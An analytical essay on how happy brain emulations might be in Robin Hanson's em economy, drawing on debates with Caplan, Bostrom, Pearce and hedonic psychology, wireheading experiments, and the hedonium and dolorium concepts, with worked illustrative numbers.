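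For example, suppose mood rises by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of productivity up to 3, then falls by a full standard deviation for each one beyond that. A survey of ordinary workers would find a correlation of about +0.3, and the straight line would predict an average day of +55. But the chosen 1,000 would be 1.4 standard deviations less happy at work than average. An hour of work would feel like −2.3, and the day would total −5.

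Such a bend is plausible. Moderately successful people may do well because they like their work and sleep properly, while reaching the very top may require an obsession that leaves little room for enjoying anything. The line could also bend the other way, if only people who find their work delightful can keep improving at it for 30 years. Hanson's advice to look at the most productive people alive is therefore sensible, because they are the closest we have to evidence about the far end of the scale. We would learn much more from sampling their moods at random moments, as the smartphone study did with ordinary workers, than from their reputation for working hard.

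### Docile workers and frightened ones

Bryan Caplan thinks employers would look for obedience as well as ability. On Econlib, he asked why most ems would not be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve their employers without complaint. He later predicted, in *Hanson's Predictions* on Bet On It, that ems would be disturbed mainly by doing a bad job for their human creators, not by events in their own lives.

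If Caplan is right, much of what Hanson writes about em friendships, loyalties and office politics is wrong, but ems could still be happy. Caplan describes the robot-like workers as content, though according to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he doesn't believe that robots can be conscious. If these workers are conscious, they might get less from their free time. A docile worker with few friends, who felt +0.5 during work and only +1 during leisure, would have a day of +11 instead of +23. A hedonist would still consider that a good day, but someone who also values friendship and autonomy for their own sake would see a larger loss.

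Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that people have varied widely in how much they work and how readily they submit. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany averaged 68 to 75 hours a week at their jobs, about as many as the example worker. Workers in rich countries today accept more open ranking and domination than most foragers would have tolerated. Yet all these people are recognisably like us, so ems could be somewhat more submissive than we are and still have ordinary human lives. In his later post, he added that the most productive people he knows are not remotely robot-like, and invited Caplan to name any who are.

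Caplan's other suggestion would be much worse for ems. Hanson had written that ems need never suffer hunger, exhaustion or pain, and Caplan asked why their creators would not threaten them with these things to make them work. Free workers can quit if an employer hurts them, but slaves cannot, and he pointed out that even Stalin's nuclear scientists feared execution if they failed to build a bomb. In a July 2016 post on Econlib, he described how an employer could make a few dozen copies of an em, give them life-or-death incentives, and record how much they achieve. The employer would then threaten all the other copies with horrible pain unless they did as well.

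According to Hanson, research on motivating workers finds that threats of pain are useful only for the most routine and physical labour. Stalin's and Hitler's slaves were not known for their productivity, and nobody gets the best work out of today's few hundred most productive people by torturing them. Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* reports that Caplan agreed that Soviet and Nazi slaves normally produced little, but dismissed most of the research on motivation because little of it deals with slaves. Hanson also argued that, because the first scans would destroy the brain, the first people scanned would either expect good treatment for their copies or have to be killed against their will.

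Hanson has the stronger argument about work that needs initiative or creative thought. But threats work badly in such jobs today partly because a boss cannot easily tell how much effort someone is putting into thinking. Test copies would remove that difficulty, because an identical copy's performance would provide a benchmark. The benchmark would not help if fear made the em think less clearly, or if the test copies had worked at a pace that nobody could keep up for long.

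The two halves of Caplan's view are also in tension. In another July post on Econlib, he says that docile slaves are more profitable because they need no coercion. An employer who can pick willing and able workers from 8 billion people should therefore have little use for threats. Fear would be more likely in jobs that no willing person does well, or under owners with only a few scans to choose from.

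### Joyless drudgery and work without consciousness

Even if early ems enjoyed their work, competition would continue after employers had chosen the first thousand. Bostrom's 2004 paper describes two possible outcomes of this competition.

In the scenario he calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun", workers are still conscious, but the things people enjoy for their own sake, such as humour, love, art, dancing, philosophy, food and friendship, have become rare or disappeared. People evolved to want these things because wanting them helped their ancestors reproduce, but these desires may stop being an advantage. The most successful workers might then spend all their time on "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", improving the eighth decimal of some economic measure.

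Hanson's ems could end up working constantly, without any new kind of mind, if those who gave up their leisure outcompeted the rest. The example worker would then work for all 16 waking hours and lose the pleasant evenings that had made up for a dull day. The day would total +8 at +0.5 an hour, or −8 at −0.5. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom illustrates the bad case with someone running on a steep treadmill whose next break, which will also be their death, is more than 49 years away. He would therefore like such workers to be able to end their existence if their lives became permanently worse than nothing. He also thinks it possible that the most productive state for most jobs is "joyful eagerness", in which case the em era could be close to paradise. An all-work life might then feel wonderful, and anyone who objected to it would have to object to what it lacked.

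The other scenario, "The Mindless Outsourcers", departs much further from Hanson's ems. It begins the same way, with uploads making many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to isolate parts of a mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that fit a common standard are more useful, so standards spread. An upload stops doing its own arithmetic because it can rent a better module, then rents a language module, and finally pays an executive module to run its personal life. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves gradually lose out. Bostrom imagines that this could end in a rich and intricate economy with nobody conscious in it.

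He allows that the most efficient arrangement might be a bundle of abilities about the size of a human mind, because modules might work well only with others made to fit them. Hanson makes the stronger baseline assumption that engineers cannot take minds apart in this way during the em era. When an Econlib reader proposed keeping an em's intellect but removing its self-awareness, Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part of the brain that could be cut out to do this while the rest kept working.

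Researchers would have a strong incentive to develop ems that need less processing power. A reader of Overcoming Bias argued that any company would prefer an em that did the same work with 10 per cent less, and that the researchers who produced it could charge a share of its wages. If an em earns 1.10 and costs 1.00 to run, cutting the cost to 0.90 would double the surplus. Once such ems were common, competition would push wages below the cost of running an unmodified em. Em researchers would have one or two thousand subjective years to find such savings before Hanson's era ended. His claim that ems would stay human-like is therefore much more likely to hold in the first months of the era than at its end.

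If nobody is conscious, there is no life to be good or bad. Kriegel's *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It* defends this view of "zombies", the philosophers' term for beings that behave exactly like us but experience nothing. Learning that you will become a zombie tomorrow and then have 900 years of wealth and success would not be good news. For a hedonist, replacing a worker whose day comes to +23 with an unconscious system would lose something good, while replacing one whose day comes to −2 would be a slight improvement.

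Kriegel doubts the second half of that. He imagines someone whose remaining life will be slightly more unpleasant than pleasant, and who could avoid it by becoming a zombie now. Kriegel would refuse, and he thinks refusing would be rational, because experience has some value apart from how pleasant it is. The same reasoning might apply to another possibility Bostrom raises, in which advanced artificial workers feel no pleasure or pain because some other system of motivation serves them better. If they were still conscious, a hedonist would value their lives at zero, but Kriegel would rather be one of them than a zombie.

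His thought experiment is less helpful for deciding whether to create the worker at −2, because the person who refuses to become a zombie already has a life to lose.

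## Allowing for workers engineered to feel better

If every waking hour of the example worker's day felt one point better, work would still be unpleasant, at −1 an hour, but leisure would rise to +4. The day would then total 10 × (−1) + 6 × 4 = +14, instead of −2. The worker would gain slightly more from this than from swapping three hours of work for leisure. An emulated brain is software, so engineers might be able to make this change directly. Whether they could do so without impairing the worker depends partly on why human moods settle at the levels they do.

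### Why good feelings fade

People recover from many misfortunes and get used to most good fortune, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. *Hedonic Capital* mentions familiar stories of people who regain their spirits after becoming disabled and lottery winners who end up little happier, and cites a growing number of formal studies. A person's mood tends to return to a level called their hedonic set point, but not always completely. Richard Lucas and his colleagues found in 2004 that Germans who had lost a job remained less satisfied with life, on average, even after finding another.

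Individual pleasures have limits too. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that hunger regulates the pleasure of eating, libido regulates the pleasure of sex, and boredom and tolerance reduce the pleasure of anything repeated. Pleasure in status is scarce because most people cannot outrank most other people.

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2005), the economists Rayo and Becker explain adaptation by treating happiness as an instrument that natural selection shaped for comparing options. The instrument has two flaws. Because the brain is finite, happiness cannot go above some maximum or below some minimum. A person also cannot tell two options apart if the happiness she expects from them differs by less than some small amount.

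Suppose a gatherer can search for fruit in either of two valleys. One yields an average of 10 pieces a day and the other 12, and each valley's daily yield follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 pieces. Her happiness runs from 0 to 1, and she cannot notice a difference in average happiness smaller than 0.05. (These numbers are invented.) If her happiness rose evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 100 pieces, it would average 0.10 in one valley and 0.12 in the other, and she could not tell which was better. If her happiness were 1 whenever she found at least 11 pieces and 0 otherwise, she would be happy on 69 per cent of days in the better valley and 31 per cent in the worse one, a difference she would easily notice.

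Rayo and Becker prove that the most useful happiness function in their model always has this form:

- *V* = 1 if *y* ≥ *ŷ*
- *V* = 0 if *y* < *ŷ*

Here *V* is happiness, *y* is what the person achieves and *ŷ* is a benchmark. As the smallest difference she can notice shrinks towards zero, the best benchmark approaches the result she should expect if she chooses as well as possible.

The benchmark has to move when circumstances change. If a wet season raised the two valleys' yields to 40 and 42 pieces, a gatherer whose benchmark was still 11 would be happy every day in either valley and would have no reason to prefer the better one. Her benchmark needs to rise to about 41. When her own luck tends to persist and she shares the weather with her neighbours, the best benchmark in one of Rayo and Becker's examples is:

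- *ŷ* = her last result + (neighbours' average now − neighbours' average last time)

So she is happy when she has improved more than her neighbours have. Getting used to success and envying the neighbours both help her judge how well she should have done. In the model, she is no happier on average in a rich decade than in a poor one, because only luck takes her above or below that benchmark.

Real moods vary gradually rather than jumping between two levels, and Rayo and Becker get smoother curves by assuming that strong feelings are physically taxing. They built the model to explain patterns psychologists had already found, so matching them is only modest evidence for it. If the model is roughly right and ems inherit the same mechanism, they would gradually stop feeling bad about low wages and good about virtual palaces.

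Ems might hold back at work if they see that success today will make tomorrow disappointing. People usually underestimate how far they will adapt, so few of them do this. But Hanson expects ems to watch the lives of older copies in the same jobs, which would show them how long the pleasure of a promotion lasts. Employers would then prefer workers who measure themselves against what they could have achieved, because holding back does not lower that benchmark.

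The model doesn't require anyone to be miserable. Rayo and Becker's results hold wherever the maximum and minimum feelings lie, as long as both are finite. Adding a point to every feeling doesn't change the differences between options, so the example worker would still prefer leisure to work by 5 points. To guide choices, feelings may have to keep resetting, but they could reset to a level well above zero.

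### Why pains may be stronger than pleasures

Evolution may also have made the worst human feelings stronger than the best. Shulman and Bostrom reason that the strength of a feeling should match the effort that was worth making to seek or avoid its cause. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all chance of reproducing again. The same time spent eating or mating matters less, because starvation takes weeks and a minute of mating produces few offspring on average. So natural selection would have favored making the pain of a burn more intense than the pleasure of food or sex.

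If this is correct, the limit on human pleasure reflects what benefited our ancestors, and other minds might exceed it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers could design pleasures as intense as the worst torments, which they call a change in hedonic range. They consider this more speculative than a change in hedonic skew, which means spending more time in the good states that humans already know. Making the example worker's hours one point better needs only a change in skew.

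In its *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, the Center for Reducing Suffering, an organisation that gives priority to preventing suffering, disputes the optimistic conclusion. It largely accepts that losses mattered more than gains in evolution. A powerful ancestor might have had a great many children, but only through continual effort, whereas a single accident could end any chance of having more. But it questions whether evolution rewarded the gains with pleasure at all. Perhaps animals seek food and sex to relieve cravings, and what we call pleasure is the relief. On some Epicurean views, an undisturbed mind already feels as good as a mind can.

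This would lower the total for the example worker's original day from −2 to −20, because an hour of leisure could score at most 0. Improving each hour of work by one point would raise the day to −10, and improving it by two would raise it to 0. Engineering could therefore stop the day from being bad, but no further improvement could make it good.

The Center cites the meditator Roger Thisdell, who reports many kinds of intense bliss and still denies that pleasure is anything positive. His testimony carries some weight because he has experienced more intense pleasure than most of his critics have. But many ordinary pleasures are poorly described as relief. Someone who laughs at an unexpected joke had no craving for it a moment earlier. A defender of the Epicurean view could say that the joke relieved an unnoticed tension, but it is hard to see how to test that.

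The Center also argues that happiness could not morally outweigh suffering even if the two were equally intense, because otherwise it could be right to torture some beings for the pleasure of others. This is a powerful objection to trading one person's agony for another's enjoyment. It is weaker when the suffering is mild and the trade is within a single life, as when an em puts up with a dull afternoon and then has a delightful evening.

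### Pearce's gradients of well-being

The British philosopher David Pearce wants to abolish suffering, and in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce 1995) he predicts that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will do this for all sentient life over the next thousand years or so. Our descendants would still feel better at some times than others, and these differences would guide what they did, but even their worst moments would be pleasant. He calls this a motivational system based on "gradients of bliss". An em lawyer with such a mind who found a mistake in her contract would feel less delighted, and would correct it to feel fully delighted again.

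Adding 3 points to each of the example worker's hours would come close to this. Work would average +1 and leisure +6, for a daily total of +46. But these are averages, and some of the worst hours would still be below zero. To lift every possible hour above zero, engineers would have to shift the whole scale up, and the best hours may already be as good as a mind can feel.

Engineers could instead halve every score and add 5, so that feelings that used to run from −10 to +10 would run from 0 to +10. Work would feel like +4 and leisure like +6.5, for a daily total of +79. But every gap between feelings would also halve, including the one between work and leisure, which would shrink from 5 points to 2.5. In Rayo and Becker's model, halving the range of happiness has the same effect on choices as doubling the smallest difference a person can notice. A lawyer might no longer feel that a sound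 clause was better than one with a small flaw. Engineers could avoid this by making the best feelings better than any human's, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest, or by making the worker more sensitive to small differences, which Rayo and Becker think would probably take more energy.

Pearce gives some evidence that people can be very happy and still function. A small minority, whom he calls "hyperthymic", have high set points without being manic. He also recounts that in the early 1950s, doctors at an American sanatorium gave veterans with tuberculosis a drug called iproniazid, which blocks an enzyme that breaks down serotonin, dopamine and similar chemicals. After a few weeks many of the patients felt exceptionally happy, although most had not been depressed beforehand, and according to Pearce the effect did not fade with continued use. This is an anecdote, and patients recovering from a dangerous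 disease had other reasons to be cheerful, though Pearce rejects this explanation. It still suggests that a small chemical change can raise mood for longer than a recreational drug does.

Mania shows the danger of raising mood too far. Pearce describes manic people who sleep little, spend recklessly, think grandiosely and cannot see that anything is wrong. An employer would not trust such a worker with careful tasks like drafting contracts. Pearce expects later generations to combine the energy of manic states with serenity and sound judgement, but his hope is not evidence that the combination is easy to produce.

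Pearce argues, less convincingly, that euphoria driven by dopamine makes people more eager to act, so happier minds could also be more productive. But Berridge's experiments on mice show that extra dopamine can increase wanting without increasing liking, so giving an em more dopamine might make it work harder without making it feel better.

### Jo Cameron's life with little pain or anxiety

Jo Cameron, a retired teacher from the Scottish Highlands, needed almost no pain relief after a normally painful hand operation in her mid-sixties. Her anaesthetist referred her to geneticists at University College London. She told them she had often cut or burned herself without noticing, and she scored the lowest possible on standard questionnaires about anxiety and depression.

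The geneticists Habib, Okorokov and colleagues found in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (2019) that Cameron lacked a short stretch of DNA near the gene for an enzyme called FAAH. The enzyme breaks down anandamide, a substance made by the body that acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis, and Cameron had unusually high levels of it. She had also inherited a common variant of the gene that reduces the enzyme's activity. In a follow-up study, *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (2023), Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues examined how the missing DNA reduces the gene's activity and found that many other genes in her cells also had unusual levels of activity.

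Cameron managed an ordinary life, with a career and a family, while feeling very little pain or worry. Her case counts against the idea that a human mind needs regular distress to work at all. It also shows that a large difference in how someone feels doesn't require a redesigned brain.

Cameron's case is much weaker evidence that ems could give up distress without harm. Researchers met her because she had survived into her sixties, and not everyone who feels no pain lives that long. In 2006 James Cox, who later worked on her case, and his colleagues described a boy in northern Pakistan who walked on hot coals and put knives through his arms as a street performer. He died just before he turned 14, after jumping off a roof. His condition had a different genetic cause and did not give him Cameron's calm, but his death shows what pain normally prevents. An em in virtual surroundings has no physical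 body to injure, so it could do without that protection more safely than Cameron or the boy.

Anxiety is harder to dismiss, because workers can miss deadlines and make careless errors in a virtual office too. Cameron reported long-standing memory lapses, such as forgetting words and where she had put her keys. Nobody knows how much her genes contributed to these lapses, or whether an ordinary amount of worry would have made her a better or worse teacher. A loss of accuracy too small to trouble a teacher might matter a great deal to an em competing with nearly identical rivals. Low scores for anxiety and depression also show only that someone has few bad hours, and don't measure how good her other hours are.

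Milder versions of her condition are probably common. A review for sports doctors, *FAAH rs324420 Polymorphism*, describes a study of women who had had breast cancer surgery. Of the 923 women sorted into three genetic groups, 72, or about one in 13, carried two copies of the common variant, and they were less sensitive to cold pain than the rest. The change has been hard to imitate, though, because drugs that block the enzyme have so far disappointed as painkillers in trials.

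### How far engineers could alter an em's mood

Hanson expects engineers to make only small tweaks because he thinks brains will still be poorly understood when ems arrive. He thinks ems are unlikely to lose any major human capacity, but engineers might weaken their inclinations towards art, sex or parenting, and might enlarge or shrink particular brain regions. In *Variations*, a later chapter of his book, he predicts an initial burst of exploration, after which the number of possible tweaks will grow slowly, perhaps adding little value.

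These limits rule out most of what Pearce imagines, but they may not rule out an extra point an hour. Weakening a worker's inclination to worry is the same kind of change as weakening an inclination to paint. Engineers would not have to understand why a change worked. They could try random changes on copies, as in the case of the reluctant lawyer, and keep the copy that felt best. Some copies would probably feel terrible, and the hours they lived would also count.

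Shulman and Bostrom think it would be easier to design happy digital minds from scratch than to make existing people equally happy. Altering a biological brain may require surgery or years of adjusting drugs, and a drastic change might destroy things people value about themselves, including their identity. Ems fall between designed minds and biological people. Editing an em needs no surgery, and Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save a copy of themselves every five subjective minutes, so a failed change would be easy to reverse. But an em still has a human's attachments and sense of self, so it might welcome a change no larger than the effect of a good holiday and refuse one that left it delighted by everything.

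Saved copies also allow a cruder kind of mood control. Hanson suggests that when an em becomes depressed or lovesick, its team may revert to a version saved before the trouble began instead of trying to cure it. The restored em would not remember the bad weeks and would probably have fewer of them ahead. This would raise the average mood of working ems without altering anyone's brain, but an em would still have lived through those bad weeks.

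### Why employers might not want happier workers

An employer who pays for output has no reason to pay for happiness as well. The thousand useful tweaks in Hanson's forecast are presumably ones that make workers more productive, so they would not include a tweak that made workers happier without changing their work. Engineers might discover such a tweak and not use it.

Happiness could still spread as a side effect. If a better mood makes people more productive, as it did in the experiment by Oswald and his colleagues, employers would adopt tweaks that improve mood to raise output. Such tweaks might also help them recruit, since more people would agree to be copied if they expected to enjoy it. But a tweak that increased only willingness would serve an employer equally well and might be easier to find.

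Competition might even favour distress. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that intense suffering evidently helped animals compete in the past, so it may also help future minds compete, including those designed to be as motivated as possible. An employer might find it cheaper to make failure agonising than to make success delightful, because a worker who avoids failure never feels the agony.

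Shulman and Bostrom's explanation of pain gives a reason to doubt this. Burns hurt so much because an animal being burned had only seconds to save its life. An em that drafts a bad clause has hours to find the mistake, and severe pain in the meantime would mostly distract it. Hanson's evidence about motivation supports the same doubt for work that requires thought. The Center's warning applies better to simple, strictly supervised tasks, and to ems whose owners do not have to persuade them to stay.

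Ems would have their own reason to pay for a better mood, and their clans could buy the tweak for all their members at once. It might be much cheaper than leisure for the same gain. The example worker gives up a tenth of its pay to swap an hour of work for an hour of leisure, and gains 5 points. If the tweak added 2 per cent to its running cost and brought 16 points, each point would cost about a sixteenth as much. An em that cared how it felt would therefore buy the tweak before it bought more leisure, although one that cared only about having more copies of itself would buy neither.

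### What a better mood would cost a clan

Suppose the extra point makes workers slightly less productive, and so slows a clan's growth by 2 per cent. The figure is invented. While rival clans double in size 50 times, the happier clan doubles 49 times, so it ends up half as large relative to them as it was at the start. After *n* doublings by its rivals, its relative size is:

- 2^(−0.02 × *n*)

Over a long enough period, this would make happy ems rare. But after the 24 monthly doublings of a two-year em era, the happier clan would have about 72 per cent of its original relative size. If half of all ems had the tweak at the beginning, 42 per cent would have it at the end. A typical em would experience those two years as two thousand. A cost of 10 per cent would reduce the clan to about 19 per cent of its original relative size over the same period.

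Suppose instead that the tweak leaves output unchanged but adds 2 per cent to the cost of running an em, perhaps because the model of its brain needs more detail. If clans pay for their growth out of the surplus their members earn above running cost, the added expense slows growth much more in a clan with a thin margin than in one with a wide margin. The growth column in the table assumes that a clan grows in proportion to its surplus.

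| Margin above subsistence | Daily surplus before | Daily surplus after | Loss of growth | Relative size after 24 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 4% | 51% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 20% | 4% |
| 1% | 0.01 | −0.01 | All of it | Cannot cover its costs |

At a margin of 50 per cent, the clan can afford the tweak and remain a serious competitor. At 10 per cent, its members live comfortably enough, but their share of the population collapses. At 1 per cent, each worker loses money. Clans that could borrow to grow would lose less ground in the first two cases, but lenders would still prefer rivals with larger surpluses.

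A worker with a margin of 1 per cent might avoid ruin by working longer. About six more minutes a day would cover the shortfall, and the day would still total +13.5. But this works only if the worker has leisure to spare. Competition would tend to cut leisure to the minimum needed to avoid harming the worker's output, and at that point the extra minutes would produce nothing worth paying for.

If every clan adopted the tweak, none would be at a disadvantage. Running an em would then cost 1.02 a day, so the wage would settle at 1.02 instead of 1.00, and in the earlier example about 24,000 lawyers would find work instead of 25,000. Someone would have to enforce the agreement, because a clan that secretly left out the tweak would save 0.02 a day on each worker. The temptation to cheat would be much smaller than under a cap on copying, which in the same example held wages at 2.00 and so gave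 clans a profit of 1.00 a day on each illegal copy. A rule about how workers feel might therefore survive in a world too divided to limit their number, provided that inspectors could tell whether an em was happy or had only learned to say it was.

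## Allowing for wireheading and minds built only for pleasure

An em with a higher set point could still notice a bad clause and care about fixing it, but a wireheaded em might not. Wireheading means stimulating the brain's reward system directly, so that pleasure no longer depends on what one does. On the example worker's scale, an em that felt +10 every hour would total +240 a day, compared with +14 for the worker whose every hour improved by a point. The idea comes from experiments in which animals and people stimulated their own brains, often thousands of times, though how much pleasure they got from it is uncertain.

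### Rats and patients who stimulated their own brains

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would keep pressing a lever just for a brief pulse of current to the septal area, a region near the middle of the brain. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that the rats pressed about as often as they would for natural rewards, so Olds and Milner inferred that the current itself was rewarding.

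*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds 1958) reviews experiments in which rats could step on a pedal to receive a shock of at most half a second to one spot in the brain. With the current off, rats pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour and about five times an hour or less after that. With an electrode in a rewarding spot, they pressed at least 200 times an hour, and in one region as many as 7,000. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes nearer the front of the brain were less driven to press. One animal that pressed 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session pressed only 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours.

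The rats also learned to run through a maze to reach the pedal, so their pressing was probably not just a compulsion that came from sitting in a small box. They took more than 100 seconds on their first run and 12 seconds on the first run of the fourth day. To get more stimulation, well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid, enduring more painful foot shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would tolerate for a meal.

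Olds thought these results greatly weakened a long-standing theory that reward is only relief from a drive such as hunger, because the rats sought out a current that added to the activity in their brains. The results are also some evidence against the Epicurean view of pleasure as relief, though each pulse might have created a craving that the next one briefly relieved. In his last publication, in 1977, Olds wrote that it was still an open question whether the rewarding sites had anything like pleasure in common.

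In 1991, Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated the lateral hypothalamus in rats, one of the places that rats will work hardest to stimulate. The current made the rats eat at least four times as much as normal, but they licked their lips no more than usual at sweet tastes and, if anything, gaped as though the tastes were bitter. The electrode seems to have increased wanting without increasing liking. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge claims that 30 years of animal results and 15 years of human results support this distinction.

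The psychiatrist Robert Heath gave some of his patients buttons to stimulate their own brains. The best known, B-19, was a depressed 24-year-old gay man whose sexuality Heath also hoped to change. In one three-hour session, B-19 pressed the button about 1,500 times according to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, or 850 times according to Gizmodo, and he protested when the session ended. Heath wrote that B-19 felt pleasure, alertness and warmth. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) also reports euphoria, relaxation and confidence.

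In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, a 1963 paper on two patients, Heath had already concluded that patients will stimulate some brain regions very often without getting pleasure from it. *Physical Control of the Mind* describes a man with narcolepsy who had a stimulator for 17 weeks. The button he pressed most made him feel "good", as if he were nearing an orgasm, but he could never reach one and often felt impatient and anxious. B-19 may have been in a similar state. For *The science of addiction*, Berridge told the BBC that the electrode made B-19 intensely aroused, and after rereading the records he disagreed with those who took the presses as a sign of pleasure.

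B-19's own reports are evidence that he felt some pleasure, though they reach us through the doctor who was testing the treatment. The number of presses adds little evidence, since someone with an itchy rash may scratch it hundreds of times a day without enjoying the day. An em's begging for more stimulation would likewise be weak evidence of pleasure. Researchers have found spots in rats' brains, each about a cubic millimetre, where a dose of opioids can double the lip-licking that sugar produces. If engineers stimulated the wrong part of an em's brain, they could produce a mind that craved every moment of its life without enjoying any of it.

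### What a wireheaded em would live on

An em in constant bliss would have no reason to do paid work such as drafting contracts. Running it would still cost money, so it could exist only if it had savings, received charity, or was funded by someone who wanted such minds to exist for their own sake.

At a worker's normal speed, savings would buy little bliss. With pay 10 per cent above running cost, an em would have to work ten days for each day of it. But an em could retire to a slower speed and live on its investments. If capital doubled every 30 days, as output does in Hanson's forecast, investments would earn about 2.3 per cent a day. An em running at human speed could then live off savings equal to about 43 days' running cost for as long as the growth lasted. A worker with the same 10 per cent margin could save that much in 430 subjective days, or roughly ten calendar hours at a thousand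 times human speed. If pay were only 1 per cent above running cost, it would take nearly 12 subjective years.

This assumes that a small saver could earn a return equal to the economy's growth rate. Even if that were true, retired wireheads would add little to the total hours lived in the em world. Over a two-year era, each would experience two years of bliss, while a typical worker would experience two thousand years of working life.

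The worker might wirehead only in its free time. Six hours of wireheading at +10 and ten hours of work at −2 would give the day a total of +40. But some of Olds's rats never tired of pressing the pedal, and an em that behaved like them would lose its job. It could avoid this by saving a copy of itself before wireheading each evening and restarting from that copy in the morning, much as Hanson's teams might do with a lovesick colleague, but the em that returned to work would remember none of the pleasure.

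A few writers have looked for forms of wireheading that leave people able to run their lives. Gómez-Emilsson (2016), in *Wireheading Done Right*, lists problems with the usual methods. Drugs lose their effect with repeated use, and withdrawal brings the opposite feeling. Electrodes seem to avoid both problems, but some people who have them neglect food, sleep and their children. People who already feel good can usually resist pressing the button that activates the electrodes. Stimulants also reinforce whatever a person is doing, so someone on methamphetamine may repeat one pleasant task for tens of hours. Gómez-Emilsson wants to combine psychological, chemical, electrical and genetic methods.

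Pearce's gradients of bliss would also keep motivation intact, by making every state pleasant but some more pleasant than others. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* doubts that our robot descendants would be altruistic enough to build such minds. Employers might be more interested in the side effect of stimulants that worries Gómez-Emilsson. A firm that gave its ems euphoria only while they drafted contracts could get workers who never wanted to stop. Whether their lives were wonderful or dreadful would depend on whether the firm had found the circuits for liking or only those for wanting.

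### Hedonium and dolorium

Someone who wanted to create as much pleasure as possible would have no reason to run a whole em. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) imagines computing hardware and software designed to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, called hedonium, and the equivalent for pain, called dolorium. Bostrom later used the term "hedonium" in *Superintelligence* (EA Forum, *Hedonium*).

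Hedonium might leave out most of what a lawyer's brain does. How much it could omit depends on whether pleasure can exist apart from the activities people enjoy. *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited* contrasts a "bolt-on view", on which music, drink and sport all become pleasant when the same circuit is active, with the view that each kind of pleasure has its own physiology. It reports that the evidence so far points to similar circuits. This would make hedonium easier to design, but a circuit that makes music pleasant may need some music to work on. The opioid experiments show rats enjoying sugar more, but not what, if anything, such a circuit would feel like if it ran alone.

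Shulman mainly asks whether a joule of energy can produce more pleasure or more pain. He expects the amounts to be equal "by symmetry". He argues that if pleasure requires links to memory, reflection and decision-making, then so does pain, and the links use energy in either case. Even if evolution made human pains stronger than human pleasures, a designer trying to maximize either one need not copy that pattern.

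A reader replied that far more states of a body are deadly than healthy, so good states might be intrinsically harder to create and maintain. Shulman answered that evolution linked pain to damage, and that artificial minds need not inherit the link. The reader then pointed out that a mind with accurate information about the world can be satisfied only if the world is in good order, which takes energy to arrange. This applies to an em that takes pleasure in a well-run office, but not to hedonium, which need not have any information about the world.

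Knutsson (2017), replying to Shulman, doubts that the question has a clear meaning. He asks us to imagine measuring fear in "fearons" and pride in "pridons", then asking which takes more energy to produce. Nobody could answer without knowing what counts as one unit of each, and he thinks the same is true of pleasure and pain. One proposed unit is the smallest difference in feeling that a person can notice, but hardware designed to produce as many noticeable differences as possible might do so without feeling especially good or bad. He also points out that the greatest total pleasure need not be the most intense. Hedonium might consist of a vast number of mild enjoyments, so even if Shulman is right about energy, the worst pains could be far stronger than the best pleasures.

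*The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* offers one way to resist Knutsson's doubt about units. It defends "dimensionalism", the theory that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary. Anyone who adds −20 for a day's work to +18 for its leisure already assumes something similar. We can at least check a worker's numbers by asking what trades it would make, such as two dull hours for one delightful one. Hedonium makes no trades, so its numbers would have to come from a theory of how physical processes produce feelings, and nobody has such a theory.

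Even with a common unit, a unit of pleasure and a unit of pain could take different amounts of resources to produce. Shulman says that symmetry seems to hold, judging by the choices agents make and the number of neurons involved. Knutsson asks how those choices support it. This is a good question, because the agents we can observe have evolved minds, and Shulman himself expects the pleasures and pains of such minds to be lopsided. The Center for Reducing Suffering also objects that he never defends the assumption of symmetry. Someone who knows of no difference can reasonably guess that the amounts are equal, but that is a much weaker claim than that they are equal.

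Finally, Knutsson argues that Shulman counts only the energy needed to run the hardware, when pain-producing hardware might be cheaper or easier to create. Our own experience makes this plausible, since anyone can cause severe pain by stimulating a nerve, while researchers have spent decades looking for the places in the brain that produce pleasure. But a developer pays for a design once and can then copy the software cheaply, so a difference in design costs would matter little to a civilisation that made vast amounts of either substance. It would matter more if it let a small group with a grudge make dolorium years before anyone could make hedonium.

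### What a tenth of a per cent of computing could do

Suppose that one unit of computing runs one em for a day, that the average worker's day comes to +1, and that a unit of hedonium produces +10,000. If hedonium takes 0.1 per cent of all computing, the average per unit is:

- 0.001 × 10,000 + 0.999 × 1 = 10 + 0.999 ≈ +11

Hedonium supplies about 91 per cent of this total. If the workers average −1 instead, the total is still about +9. The table adds an equal amount of dolorium, first at the same efficiency and then at 20 per cent higher efficiency. All the figures are invented.

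| Use of the computing | Workers at +1 | Workers at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers only | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.1% hedonium | +11.0 | +9.0 |
| 0.1% hedonium and 0.1% dolorium | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| The same, with dolorium 20% more efficient | −1.0 | −3.0 |

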